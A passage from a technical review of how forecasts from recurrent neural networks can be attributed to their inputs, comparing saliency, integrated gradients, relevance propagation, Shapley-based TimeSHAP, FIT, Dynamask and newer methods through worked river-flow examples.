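At each step, the LSTM adds the product of the input gate and the candidate to its memory. Both factors depend on the current input and on the previous hidden state. Murdoch and colleagues rewrite each factor exactly as a sum of contributions. If we leave out the constants, the gate becomes $a + b$ and the candidate $p + q$, where $a$ and $p$ come from today's input and $b$ and $q$ from the past. Their product is

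$$(a + b)(p + q) = ap + bq + aq + bp$$

The term $ap$ comes from today alone and $bq$ from the past alone, but $aq$ and $bp$ arise only because the two occurred together. An attribution that gives each input one score has to allocate these two joint terms among the inputs.

Suppose temperature controls the gate and precipitation controls the candidate. The gate is 0.9 on a warm day and 0.1 on a freezing day, and the candidate is 0.8 on both. The memory gains the product of the two, which is 0.72 on the warm day and 0.08 on the freezing day. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defend a rule that gives all the credit to the candidate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. On the warm day, precipitation then gets credit for the full 0.72 and temperature gets none, although the gain would have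 been 0.64 smaller on a freezing day. The rule is consistent, but it would mislead a hydrologist who wanted to know whether the warmth mattered.

The same problem arises with language. In a restaurant review, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, though "favorite" on its own is positive. Four other attribution methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. The method of Murdoch and colleagues, which keeps track of the mixed terms, scored it as positive and "used to be" as negative, which matches how people read the phrase. But a simpler model's coefficients helped Murdoch and colleagues choose such cases and check their word scores, so the comparison is better evidence that the scores are plausible to people than that they are faithful to the network.

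### Neighbouring days resemble each other

One model might forecast $2x_t$ and another $x_t + x_{t-1}$, where $x_t$ is today's temperature. If temperature changes little from day to day, the two models make almost the same forecasts. But a faithful attribution gives today's temperature all the credit in the first model and half of it in the second. We cannot tell from the accuracy of the forecasts which of these a network has learned.

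Training does not treat the two alike, however. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed networks without gates or tanh, in which a number $b$ multiplies the old state at each step. Starting from small weights, training builds a positive memory only if

$$\frac{s_{T-1}}{s_T} > \frac{C_{T-1,T}}{C_{T,T}}$$

Here $s_T$ and $s_{T-1}$ measure how strongly the target correlates with the last input and the one before it. The right-hand side is the correlation between those two inputs. So the network stores the previous input only if the task depends on it more than the current input already accounts for.

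In one of their examples, the target's correlation with the inputs falls by a factor of 0.6 for each step back. With uncorrelated inputs, $b$ settles at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.3, it settles at 0.41, and at 0.6 the network keeps no memory. At 0.9, $b$ becomes −0.5 and the network responds to changes in the input instead of its level. The threshold also held on nineteen real series, some of them from weather and hydrology. An LSTM is more complicated, but it could also use today's temperature as a substitute for yesterday's. If it does, an attribution to today would describe the model correctly but would not help much in identifying which day melted the snow.

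*Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that a network's state becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights as its memory lengthens, particularly when the inputs are correlated. For example, a memory that multiplies its old value by 0.99 and adds the new input settles at 100 if the input is always 1. With a factor of 0.995, it settles at 200. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, both memories stay near 0.5 in size. So two training runs that end with slightly different weights may produce networks with very different states, and an explanation of one network's memory may not apply to the other.

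### Forecasts as inputs

A recursive forecaster also uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs, and these are not observed values. Suppose a simple model forecasts the next value as 0.8 times the latest value plus 0.1 times the one before. If its first forecast is 10 units too high, that error alone makes the second 8 units too high and the third $0.8 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 10 = 7.4$ units too high.

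To trace the third forecast back to observations, we can substitute backwards in this model and obtain

$$\hat{y}_{N+3} = 0.672\, y_N + 0.074\, y_{N-1}$$

which contains only observations. In an LSTM there is no such tidy formula, because each forecast that goes back in also changes the gates, and hence how the next inputs enter the memory. With DeepAR there is a separate chain of random draws for every simulated future, so an explanation of the forecast range has to summarise many chains.

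Recursive models may also work differently in training and in use, because developers often train them on the true previous values, which are not available for future days. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) treats training and use as possibly different modes in its analysis of the states towards which a recurrent network settles. An explanation computed with the true values may therefore fail to describe the network when it runs on its own forecasts.

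### Vanishing saliency

The simplest attribution is saliency, the size of the output's gradient with respect to an input. It measures how much the output would change per unit of change in the input, for very small changes. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues argue that saliency in recurrent networks fades for early inputs, even when those inputs matter.

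Let $S$ be the output after the last step $T$, and $x_t$ an earlier input. By the chain rule,

$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T} \cdot \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial h_{T-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

Each factor of the form $\partial h_i / \partial h_{i-1}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how much each number in the new state changes when each number in the old state changes slightly. The first and last factors each appear once, but the number of Jacobians grows with the age of the input, so there are 50 for an input from 50 days ago.

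In a plain recurrent network, each Jacobian combines the recurrent weights with the slope of tanh, which is at most 1. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio showed in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) that if every Jacobian shrinks vectors by at least a fixed proportion, the product of the Jacobians shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If some Jacobians stretch vectors, the product can explode.

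The LSTM's Jacobian has more parts, because the previous hidden state enters all three gates and the candidate, and each of these adds a term containing recurrent weights. Ismail and colleagues argue that these terms vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. For a single cell, each Jacobian is then roughly $f_t\, o_t\, (1 - \tanh^2 c_t)$, the product of the forget gate, the output gate and the slope of tanh at the current memory. They conclude that the forget gate determines how much saliency remains.

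The conclusion is broadly right, but the formula makes the decay look too fast. It applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, whereas the cell state passes from one step to the next without going through either. *ITNet* (2026) follows the cell state instead and obtains a product of forget gates. If the terms with recurrent weights are small, the whole gradient for one cell is then

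$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; o_T \left(1 - \tanh^2(c_T)\right)\; f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The output gate and the slope now appear only once, at the end, so the gradient shrinks much less. If the output gate is 0.8, the memory is 1 and the forget gate is 0.9, the formula of Ismail and colleagues leaves 0.000006 of the gradient after ten steps, while the forget gates alone leave 0.35.

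Even so, a long product of numbers below 1 becomes small. A forget gate of 0.9, multiplied over 50 steps, gives about 0.005. In a river model with daily steps and a gate of 0.99, rain from a year ago would have about 0.026, or a fortieth, of the saliency of similar rain today. Arras and colleagues note that all inputs receive equal credit only if the forget gates are at or close to 1.

A gate's average value does not show how much earlier information remains. If a gate is 1 on 364 days and 0 on one day, its average is about 0.997, but nothing from before that day remains. A constant gate with the same average would keep about 37 per cent of the initial information over the year.

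The terms with recurrent weights are not always negligible either. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) divided the LSTM's gradient into one part that runs through the cell state and another that runs through the hidden states. When the weights are large, the second part can be much larger than the first. When they blocked the second part at random during training, accuracy on a task that required the network to reproduce symbols after 300 steps rose from about 82 per cent at best to 100 per cent, which suggests that the cell state carries most of the long-term information. They studied gradients with respect to weights, but the gradient with respect to an input runs through the same states. In a network with large weights, an early input may therefore have a considerable gradient that one would not predict from the forget gates alone.

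### A test with a known signal

To check whether saliency vanishes in practice, Ismail and colleagues built artificial series with 100 features and 100 time steps. They filled each series with random noise, then added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the block in the other, so a network could tell the classes apart only by using the block. They placed the block in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30, and in one dataset its position varied.

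They scored the overlap between the saliency map $R$ and the series $x$ by dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The table compares a standard LSTM with two modified ones, one with self-attention and one with input-cell attention, which the group proposed. Self-attention lets the output draw on the hidden states of all steps. The LSTM with self-attention was 100 per cent accurate in all four cases.

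| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy, % | LSTM overlap | Self-attention overlap | Input-cell accuracy, % | Input-cell overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.124 |
| Late | 100.0 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 100.0 | 0.110 |
| Varying | 49.1 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 77.6 | 0.104 |

The middle position gives the clearest evidence. The LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of the series correctly, so it must have used the signal, yet its saliency map had an overlap of 0.000. The early position does not show the same thing, because an accuracy of 53.4 per cent is little better than guessing between two classes. The network had not learned to use the signal, so a saliency map should not highlight it. Ismail and colleagues nevertheless illustrate vanishing saliency with a series of this kind.

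In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) help explain why recurrent networks can fail to learn long-range dependencies. A forget gate near 1 preserves the training signal, but the network must first learn to keep the gate there, and the signal for learning this fades along the same path. They trained small GRUs and LSTMs to compare the first and last symbols of a sequence. On long sequences accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which a network would score if it recognised which pair of symbols was in use but guessed whether the two were equal. When they moved both symbols into the last ten positions in a fifth of the training examples, accuracy on the original long task stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. A river record may contain a similarly helpful mixture of short and long delays, since some snow melts within days and some lies for months.

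The overlap formula compares the map with the whole series, including the noise, so even a map that marked exactly the right block would score below 1. It also penalises a map whose values are all small, even if the pattern is right. A second score measures the distance from an ideal map, and a blank map would score exactly 1. With the signal in the middle, the LSTM scored 1.003 and the version with input-cell attention scored 0.891, so the maps from the new version were only slightly better than blank ones.

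Ismail and colleagues ran a more realistic test on brain scans, training networks to tell from 48 time steps whether a person had been gambling or doing a memory task. The person was resting during the last ten steps, and networks trained on the resting period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 per cent of the inputs in the top tenth of the standard LSTM's saliency ranking came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the inputs ranked highest for the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 per cent. The standard LSTM was therefore relying on inputs that its own saliency map had not ranked highest.

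### Input-cell attention

The remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose is to give early inputs a shorter path to the output. At step $t$, an ordinary LSTM cell receives only $x_t$. With input-cell attention, it receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\right), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

The matrix $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, one per row, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices learned in training. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each row of $A_t$ holds one such set of weights, so each row of $M_t$ is a different weighted average of the inputs in $X_t$. In their experiments, Ismail and colleagues also averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector before passing it to the cell.

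At the last step, the cell receives a mixture that includes the first input. If the first day has a weight of 0.2, a small change to that day's input reaches the last cell directly, multiplied by roughly 0.2 (the change also alters the weights) instead of by 99 Jacobians. When Ismail and colleagues applied the attention only in the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a standard LSTM but still faded.

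To use input-cell attention, a flood agency that already has an ordinary LSTM would have to train a new network, and the resulting map would explain the new network's forecasts rather than the old one's. The new network may also be less accurate. When the signal's position varied, input-cell attention reached 77.6 per cent accuracy, whereas self-attention reached 100. Input-cell attention also did not always improve the maps. Adding it to an LSTM that already had self-attention raised the overlap from 0.048 to 0.124 for early signals but lowered it from 0.048 to 0.014 for signals in the middle.

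Networks without recurrence are hard to explain too. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (Ismail, 2022), a thesis that includes the group's 2020 benchmark, reports that saliency methods applied to transformers and convolutional networks often find the right time step but mark almost every feature in it as important.

### When a small gradient is right

A small gradient for an early input may correctly reflect that the input has little effect on the forecast. Park and colleagues describe networks that return to a single resting state regardless of what happened before. In such a network, a disturbance fades, and the gradient fades with it. If a river model retains no information about snow by July, January's snowfall should have no saliency in an August forecast, and an explanation that gave it some would be unfaithful.

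A network with two resting states behaves differently. Take a single cell with the rule $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and a starting value of 0. If all inputs after the first are 0, the state settles near 0.96 when the first input is 1 and near −0.96 when it is −1. The first input permanently determines where the state settles, but ten steps later the gradient with respect to that input is only about 0.00000002, because changing it from 1 to 1.01 makes practically no difference. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient as an input moves from a neutral value to its actual one, would capture the first input's effect.

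A river model might use such a cell to record that the ground has frozen. The frost would affect the forecast, but the saliency of the night the ground froze would be close to zero, because a slightly colder night would have made no difference. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* traces this conflict to a 1994 analysis, which found a trade-off between storing information robustly against noise and keeping gradients from vanishing, so a very reliable memory can have a vanishing gradient.

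Small gradients can also add up. If a thousand inputs each have a gradient of 0.001 and all of them rise by 1, the output may rise by about 1. The signal in the artificial series was spread over a large block of such inputs, as is the signal from a winter's snow. Each input could look negligible on a map that shows one value per day and variable.

One can test whether a network has forgotten an event by removing the event from the inputs and running the network again. If replacing the freezing night with a mild one barely changes the forecast, the network may have forgotten the frost. But the nights before and after were probably cold too, and any of them could have switched the cell, so it would be safer to replace the entire cold spell.

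## How can a forecast be traced back to its inputs?

Several families of attribution methods trace a forecast back to its inputs, but they can disagree about which day mattered most, even when the network is small enough to compute by hand.

Consider a network with one memory cell and no gates. At each step it keeps 0.8 of the old memory and adds the new input, and its forecast is the final memory. Suppose the memory starts at 0 and the inputs are 5, 0 and 1, which could be centimetres of rain on three days. The memory is then 5, 4 and finally 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2. In terms of the inputs, the forecast is

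$$\hat{y} = 0.64\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 + x_3$$

The gradients are 0.64, 0.8 and 1, so saliency ranks the third day highest and the first day, when it rained heavily, lowest. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of 3.2, 0 and 1, which add up to the forecast of 4.2. About three quarters of the forecast comes from the first day.

The gradient measures how much one more centimetre of rain on a given day would add to the forecast, which helps in judging how much a faulty rain gauge could distort it. The contribution measures how much the rain that fell added to the forecast, which is closer to what a duty officer wants to know about a flood warning.

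But a contribution always involves a comparison. The 3.2 is the difference between the forecast with 5 centimetres on the first day and the forecast with none. We could also compare each day with the three-day average of 2 centimetres. Researchers call the input used for comparison the baseline.

| | First day (5) | Second day (0) | Third day (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | – |
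| Contribution, baseline 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Contribution, baseline 2 | 1.92 | −1.6 | −1 | −0.68 |

With the second baseline, the dry day has a large negative contribution because it was drier than average. The contributions now sum to −0.68, the difference between the forecast of 4.2 and the 4.88 that the network would predict from three average days.

### Integrated gradients

In this small network the gradients are the same for all inputs, but in an LSTM they change with the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example of why this matters. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

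Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

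A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 points, which *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes as enough to come within 5 per cent. A recurrent memory can need far more. In the earlier cell with two resting states, a first input of 1 raises the state ten steps later from 0 to about 0.96, so that input should receive a score of about 0.96. But nearly all of the change happens while the input rises from 0 to about 0.003. With 20 evenly spaced points the sum is about 0.0005, and with 300 it is only about 0.4. Completeness requires the scores to add up to about 0.96, so a different total reveals the error, and the sum is worth checking for every forecast.

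The straight line is also a choice, because any path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the right sum. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results provide a principled reason to use integrated gradients, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

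### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the forecast and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that feed it. For a weighted sum, Arras and colleagues use the rule

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\epsilon_s + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j's}}\, R_s$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{js}$ is the weight from $j$ to $s$, and $R_s$ is the relevance that $s$ has to divide. Each neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. In the rain example, the final memory of 4.2 passes 3.2 to the old memory and 1 to the third day's rain. The 3.2 then goes entirely to the first day, since the second day added nothing. The result is again 3.2, 0 and 1.

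The small number $\epsilon_s$, which has the same sign as the sum, prevents division by a number close to zero. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −2.99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. Without $\epsilon_s$, they would receive 300 and −299. With $\epsilon_s = 0.5$, they receive about 5.88 and −5.86, which add up to only 0.02, so nearly all of the relevance is lost. The constants in each layer also absorb some relevance. LRP scores therefore add up to the forecast only approximately.

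An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals such as the candidate, and there Arras and colleagues apply their rule of giving the signal all the credit:

$$(R_{\mathrm{gate}}, R_{\mathrm{signal}}) = (0, R_{\mathrm{product}})$$

They justify this rule by approximating the product around the nearest point where it is zero. At that point, the gate is unchanged and the signal is 0. The baseline for the warm, wet day is therefore an equally warm day without rain, so rain got credit for the full 0.72.

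*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at such a product, the rule is the same as gradient times input with the gate held constant. The rule is therefore easy to program, and LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. The gradients of two such networks are always the same, because they depend only on how the output responds to the inputs.

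Arras and colleagues also found that their rule can miss an important event. They trained a modified LSTM, with input gates but no forget or output gates, to predict the reward in a simple game where coins counted only after the player had picked up a bag. The network used the bag to open an input gate, so the rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the bag. When the researchers let some relevance pass through the gates, the bag received some too. An explanation of a flood forecast could likewise omit a thaw that opens a gate for later rain.

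*MambaLRP* (2024) instead divides the relevance equally between gate and signal, for a newer type of sequence model. When Arras and colleagues tested equal division on ordinary LSTMs, it did much worse than their own rule.

### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

One can change a network's inputs and see how the forecast changes, without examining the network's internals. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) starts from a baseline and restores the real inputs one group at a time, for example the recent trend, then the promotions. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when that group is restored, so the baseline forecast and the contributions add up exactly to the forecast made from the real inputs.

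But the individual contributions depend on the order. Suppose the baseline for the warm, wet day is a freezing, dry one, with a gate of 0.1 and a candidate of 0. If we restore the rain first, it adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the memory, and the warmth then adds 0.64. If we restore the warmth first, it adds nothing, and the rain then adds all 0.72.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders. Here rain receives (0.08 + 0.72)/2 = 0.40 and warmth (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32. For $m$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

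$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of inputs that does not contain $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the forecast when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Integrated gradients give the same answer as Shapley values here, but not in general. Suppose a model computes snowmelt as the smaller of two quantities, the snow on the ground and the amount that the day's heat could melt. If both have a baseline of 0, and the actual values are 1 for the snow and 3 for the amount the heat could melt, the melt is 1. Integrated gradients attribute all of it to the snow, which was the limiting quantity, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the same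 minimum function, concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

With 365 daily inputs, the number of possible sets has 110 digits. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples some of them and fits a linear model to the resulting forecasts:

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_m z_m$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ has its real value and 0 if it has the baseline value. The fit gives a sample with $|z|$ real inputs the weight

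$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

With these weights, and with every possible set included, the coefficients $w_i$ are the Shapley values.

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. They point out that KernelSHAP changes only the current time step and ignores the hidden state, which carries information from earlier steps. TimeSHAP changes inputs throughout the sequence, replacing them with each variable's average in the training data. It can score whole time steps, whole variables or single cells, where a cell is the value of one variable at one time step. To score cells, it first finds the important time steps and variables, then scores the cells where they cross and combines the other cells into a few groups.

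To reduce the number of sets, TimeSHAP groups old time steps together:

1. Divide the sequence into the latest step and one block containing everything before it.
2. Compute the Shapley value of the old block, which takes only four runs of the network.
3. If the value is larger in size than a chosen tolerance, move the boundary back one step and repeat.
4. Once the value falls below the tolerance, treat the old block as a single input and score the remaining steps separately.

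Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects bank fraud, which is a recurrent network but not a forecaster. With a tolerance of 0.025, grouping shortened the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. The share of sequences for which they could compute exact values rose from 10 to 58 per cent. The standard deviation of the estimates over ten runs was still nearly as large as the mean. On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the fraud score, so more than half came through the network's memory. The client's age also had unexpectedly high importance scores, and a later audit confirmed that false alarms were more common for older clients.

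TimeSHAP's grouping can hide important weather events whose effects cancel out, because it treats old events as unimportant if their total effect is small. In the rain example with a baseline of 2, the first two days contribute 1.92 and −1.6, which total 0.32. With a tolerance of 0.5, TimeSHAP would group them as unimportant, although each had a larger effect than the third day. An explanation of a river forecast could likewise omit a wet autumn followed by a dry winter.

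### Realistic replacements

Baselines can create inputs that never occur. If we restore a day's heavy rain but keep the average sunshine, the network receives a downpour under a fairly clear sky, and it may never have seen such a day in training. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the consequences with a few small formulas. Suppose that $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$ in the data, and compare two models:

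$$f_A = x_2, \qquad f_B = x_2 + 0.5\,(x_2 - 0.5\,x_1)$$

On real data the bracket is always zero, so the two models make identical forecasts. But the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 0 in the first model and −0.25 in the second. In a case of this form, all eight methods in the comparison, including integrated gradients and TimeSHAP, gave $x_1$ a non-zero score for the second model.

The paper counts this as a failure. But if a broken sensor disturbed the relation between the two inputs, only the second model would go wrong, because it uses $x_1$, and an operator would want to know that. The paper's objection is stronger for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on ordinary data.

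FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, avoids fixed baselines. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, first train a second network to generate plausible values of the inputs from their past. They then ask how far one of today's observations explains the change in the predicted distribution since yesterday:

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

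$X_{0:t}$ is all the data up to today, and $x_{S,t}$ is the part of today's data being examined. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The first term measures the whole change in the prediction since yesterday. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained when, of today's data, only $x_{S,t}$ is known. It is computed by drawing the rest of today's values many times from the generator and averaging the predictions.

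Suppose that today's data raise the mean of a flow forecast from 4 to 6 while the standard deviation stays at 1. The divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared difference between their means, so the first term is 2. If today's rain alone would give a mean of 5.5, the second term is 0.125 and rain's score is 2 − 0.125 = 1.875. If temperature alone would give a mean of 4.5, the second term is 1.125 and temperature's score is 2 − 1.125 = 0.875.

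Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on recurrent classifiers with simulated and clinical data. FIT scores each observation by its immediate effect, which is a serious limitation for rivers. Snow that falls in January may hardly change that day's flow forecast, and would then score close to zero even if it caused a flood in May. A successor, WinIT, adds up each observation's effects over a window of later predictions.

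Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, learns a mask with a value $m$ between 0 and 1 for each input at each time step. It replaces each value $x$ by a mixture with a smoothed value $\bar{x}$, for instance a moving average of the same series:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1 - m)\,\bar{x}$$

Training adjusts the mask to keep as few real values as possible while leaving the forecast nearly unchanged. Because the smoothed values stay close to the local course of the series, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* rates FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as closest to meeting the requirements it sets out.

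Such a mask can give yet another result in the rain example. Suppose it can keep only one real value and must replace the others with the average of 2. Keeping the 5 gives a forecast of 6.8, while keeping the 1 gives 3.88, which is much closer to the original forecast of 4.2. The mask selects the third day because the errors from replacing the first two nearly cancel. The selected value is the one that comes closest to reproducing the forecast, which need not be the one that contributed most.

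### Which baseline for a river?

Zhao and colleagues say the baseline is usually zero or the mean of the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects.

A river has no obvious equivalent. Zero rain means a dry day, but zero degrees Celsius is the temperature at which snow begins to melt. Developers also commonly rescale each input to a mean of 0, and a baseline of zero then represents average weather. A year of such days would have constant drizzle and no frost. To produce a forecast near zero, the baseline would have to be something like a long drought, and the attribution would then have to explain the river's entire flow, including what is normal for the season.

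It is more useful to choose a baseline that fits the question. If a duty officer asks why the river will be higher than usual for May, the weather before a typical May is a sensible comparison. One can also repeat the calculation with several real years as baselines. If the same storm contributes most each time, the choice of baseline hardly affects the explanation of that forecast.

### AIChronoLens

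Mobile phone operators often use LSTMs to forecast traffic so that they can allocate capacity. In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM with 200 cells on traffic measured every three minutes in a European city. The model predicted each value from the previous 20. They computed LRP scores for the test data and sorted the score profiles by shape into four clusters. Within each cluster, very different traffic patterns had produced similar scores, and the same happened with SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. They concluded that standard attributions are ambiguous and do not show why a model makes errors.

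This shows that a profile of scores is hard to interpret without the series that produced it. The scores could still be faithful, because a model that relies only on the latest value should give the same scores to all series that end with that value, however much they differ before it.

AIChronoLens combines the two. It rescales the input series to run from −1 to 1 and builds a table of how each pair of values relates, known as a Gramian angular field:

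$$G_{ij} = \tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_j - \sqrt{1 - \tilde{x}_i^2}\,\sqrt{1 - \tilde{x}_j^2}$$

An entry in the table is near 1 if both values are peaks or both are troughs, and near −1 if one is a peak and the other a trough. AIChronoLens then computes the correlation between each row and the attribution scores. The rain series of 5, 0 and 1 becomes 1, −1 and −0.6, which is also the first row of its table. That row's correlation with the attribution scores of 3.2, 0 and 1 is 0.99, and the other two rows give −0.99 and −0.89, so the scores follow the peaks and troughs closely.

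As the window moves forward, these correlations form triangular patterns. Fernández Pérez and colleagues found that clear triangles coincided with small errors and blurred ones with large errors, especially when traffic fell abruptly. They traced the large errors to a lack of such falls in the training data. After they added artificial examples and retrained, the mean absolute error around abrupt falls dropped by about a third, from 0.921 to 0.619, but the error over the whole test set rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69. The new network also had an extra function before its output, so the added data may not account for all of the improvement.

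AIChronoLens calculates everything from the input series and the existing scores, without taking new measurements of the network, so if the scores are unfaithful, the correlations will be too. It provides a way to spot moments when the model may be forecasting poorly. It handles one series and one step of the forecast horizon at a time. The paper also contradicts itself, linking higher learning rates to stronger correlations in one place and to weaker ones in another.

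### Several steps and a range

For a river model that reads 365 days of five variables, explaining one day's flow takes 1,825 scores, and explaining a three-day forecast takes 5,475. The inputs for later days may include a weather forecast, which needs scores of its own. If the rain network's input for the fourth day is a predicted 2 centimetres of rain, its next forecast is 0.8 × 4.2 + 2 = 5.36. The three observed days contribute 2.56, 0 and 0.8, and the predicted rain contributes the other 2, more than a third of the total.

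When a forecast is a distribution, one has to choose which part to explain. Suppose the rain network also gives a standard deviation of $1 + 0.5\,x_3$, because recent rain makes the outcome less certain. The standard deviation is then 1.5, and if the distribution is normal, its 0.9 quantile is 4.2 + 1.28 × 1.5 = 6.12. With a baseline of zero, the third day contributes 1 to the mean but 1.64 to the quantile. A flood agency that bases its warnings on the quantile should get an explanation of the quantile. FIT deals with the whole distribution, but its score does not show whether an observation raised the forecast, lowered it or widened the range.

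Models such as DeepAR use random draws to simulate many possible futures. The forecasts from the original and altered inputs should use the same draws, because otherwise part of the difference between them will be due to chance.

Some methods address the horizon directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to models of intensive-care patients that make a prediction at every time step, and explains each prediction from the inputs up to that point. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) construct a table with one row for each past time step and one column for each step of the forecast. They move a window along the series, measure how far the network's internal representation shifts at each move, and call the size of the shift $m$. The score for a lag of $j$ steps and a horizon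 $h$ is

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

and a softmax turns the scores for each horizon into shares. Only $s_h$ depends on the horizon, and the researchers set it to grow with $h$. The method thus assumes that longer forecasts draw on older data, and cannot discover whether a particular model does. The formula also adds a term that is never negative for each further step back, so older lags should never score lower than recent ones. The example that Li and colleagues show for weather data has the opposite pattern, so the published formula may not match what they ran.

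*FreqLens* (2026) attributes a forecast to frequencies instead of time steps. This could suit electricity demand, where "the daily cycle" is a more natural explanation than a list of hours, but it would do little to identify a single storm.

Of these methods from 2025 and 2026, only AIChronoLens has results for a recurrent forecaster. Li and colleagues tested NVExplain on MOMENT, a foundation model without recurrence, and FreqLens's comparison covers transformers and a linear model. Kechyn used a convolutional network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, and the attributions suggested that promotions mattered strongly for only about a fifth of the 40 products examined. Kechyn's method only requires running the model on altered inputs, so it could be applied unchanged to an LSTM, but the order in which one restores the inputs would still affect the result.

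## How can we tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

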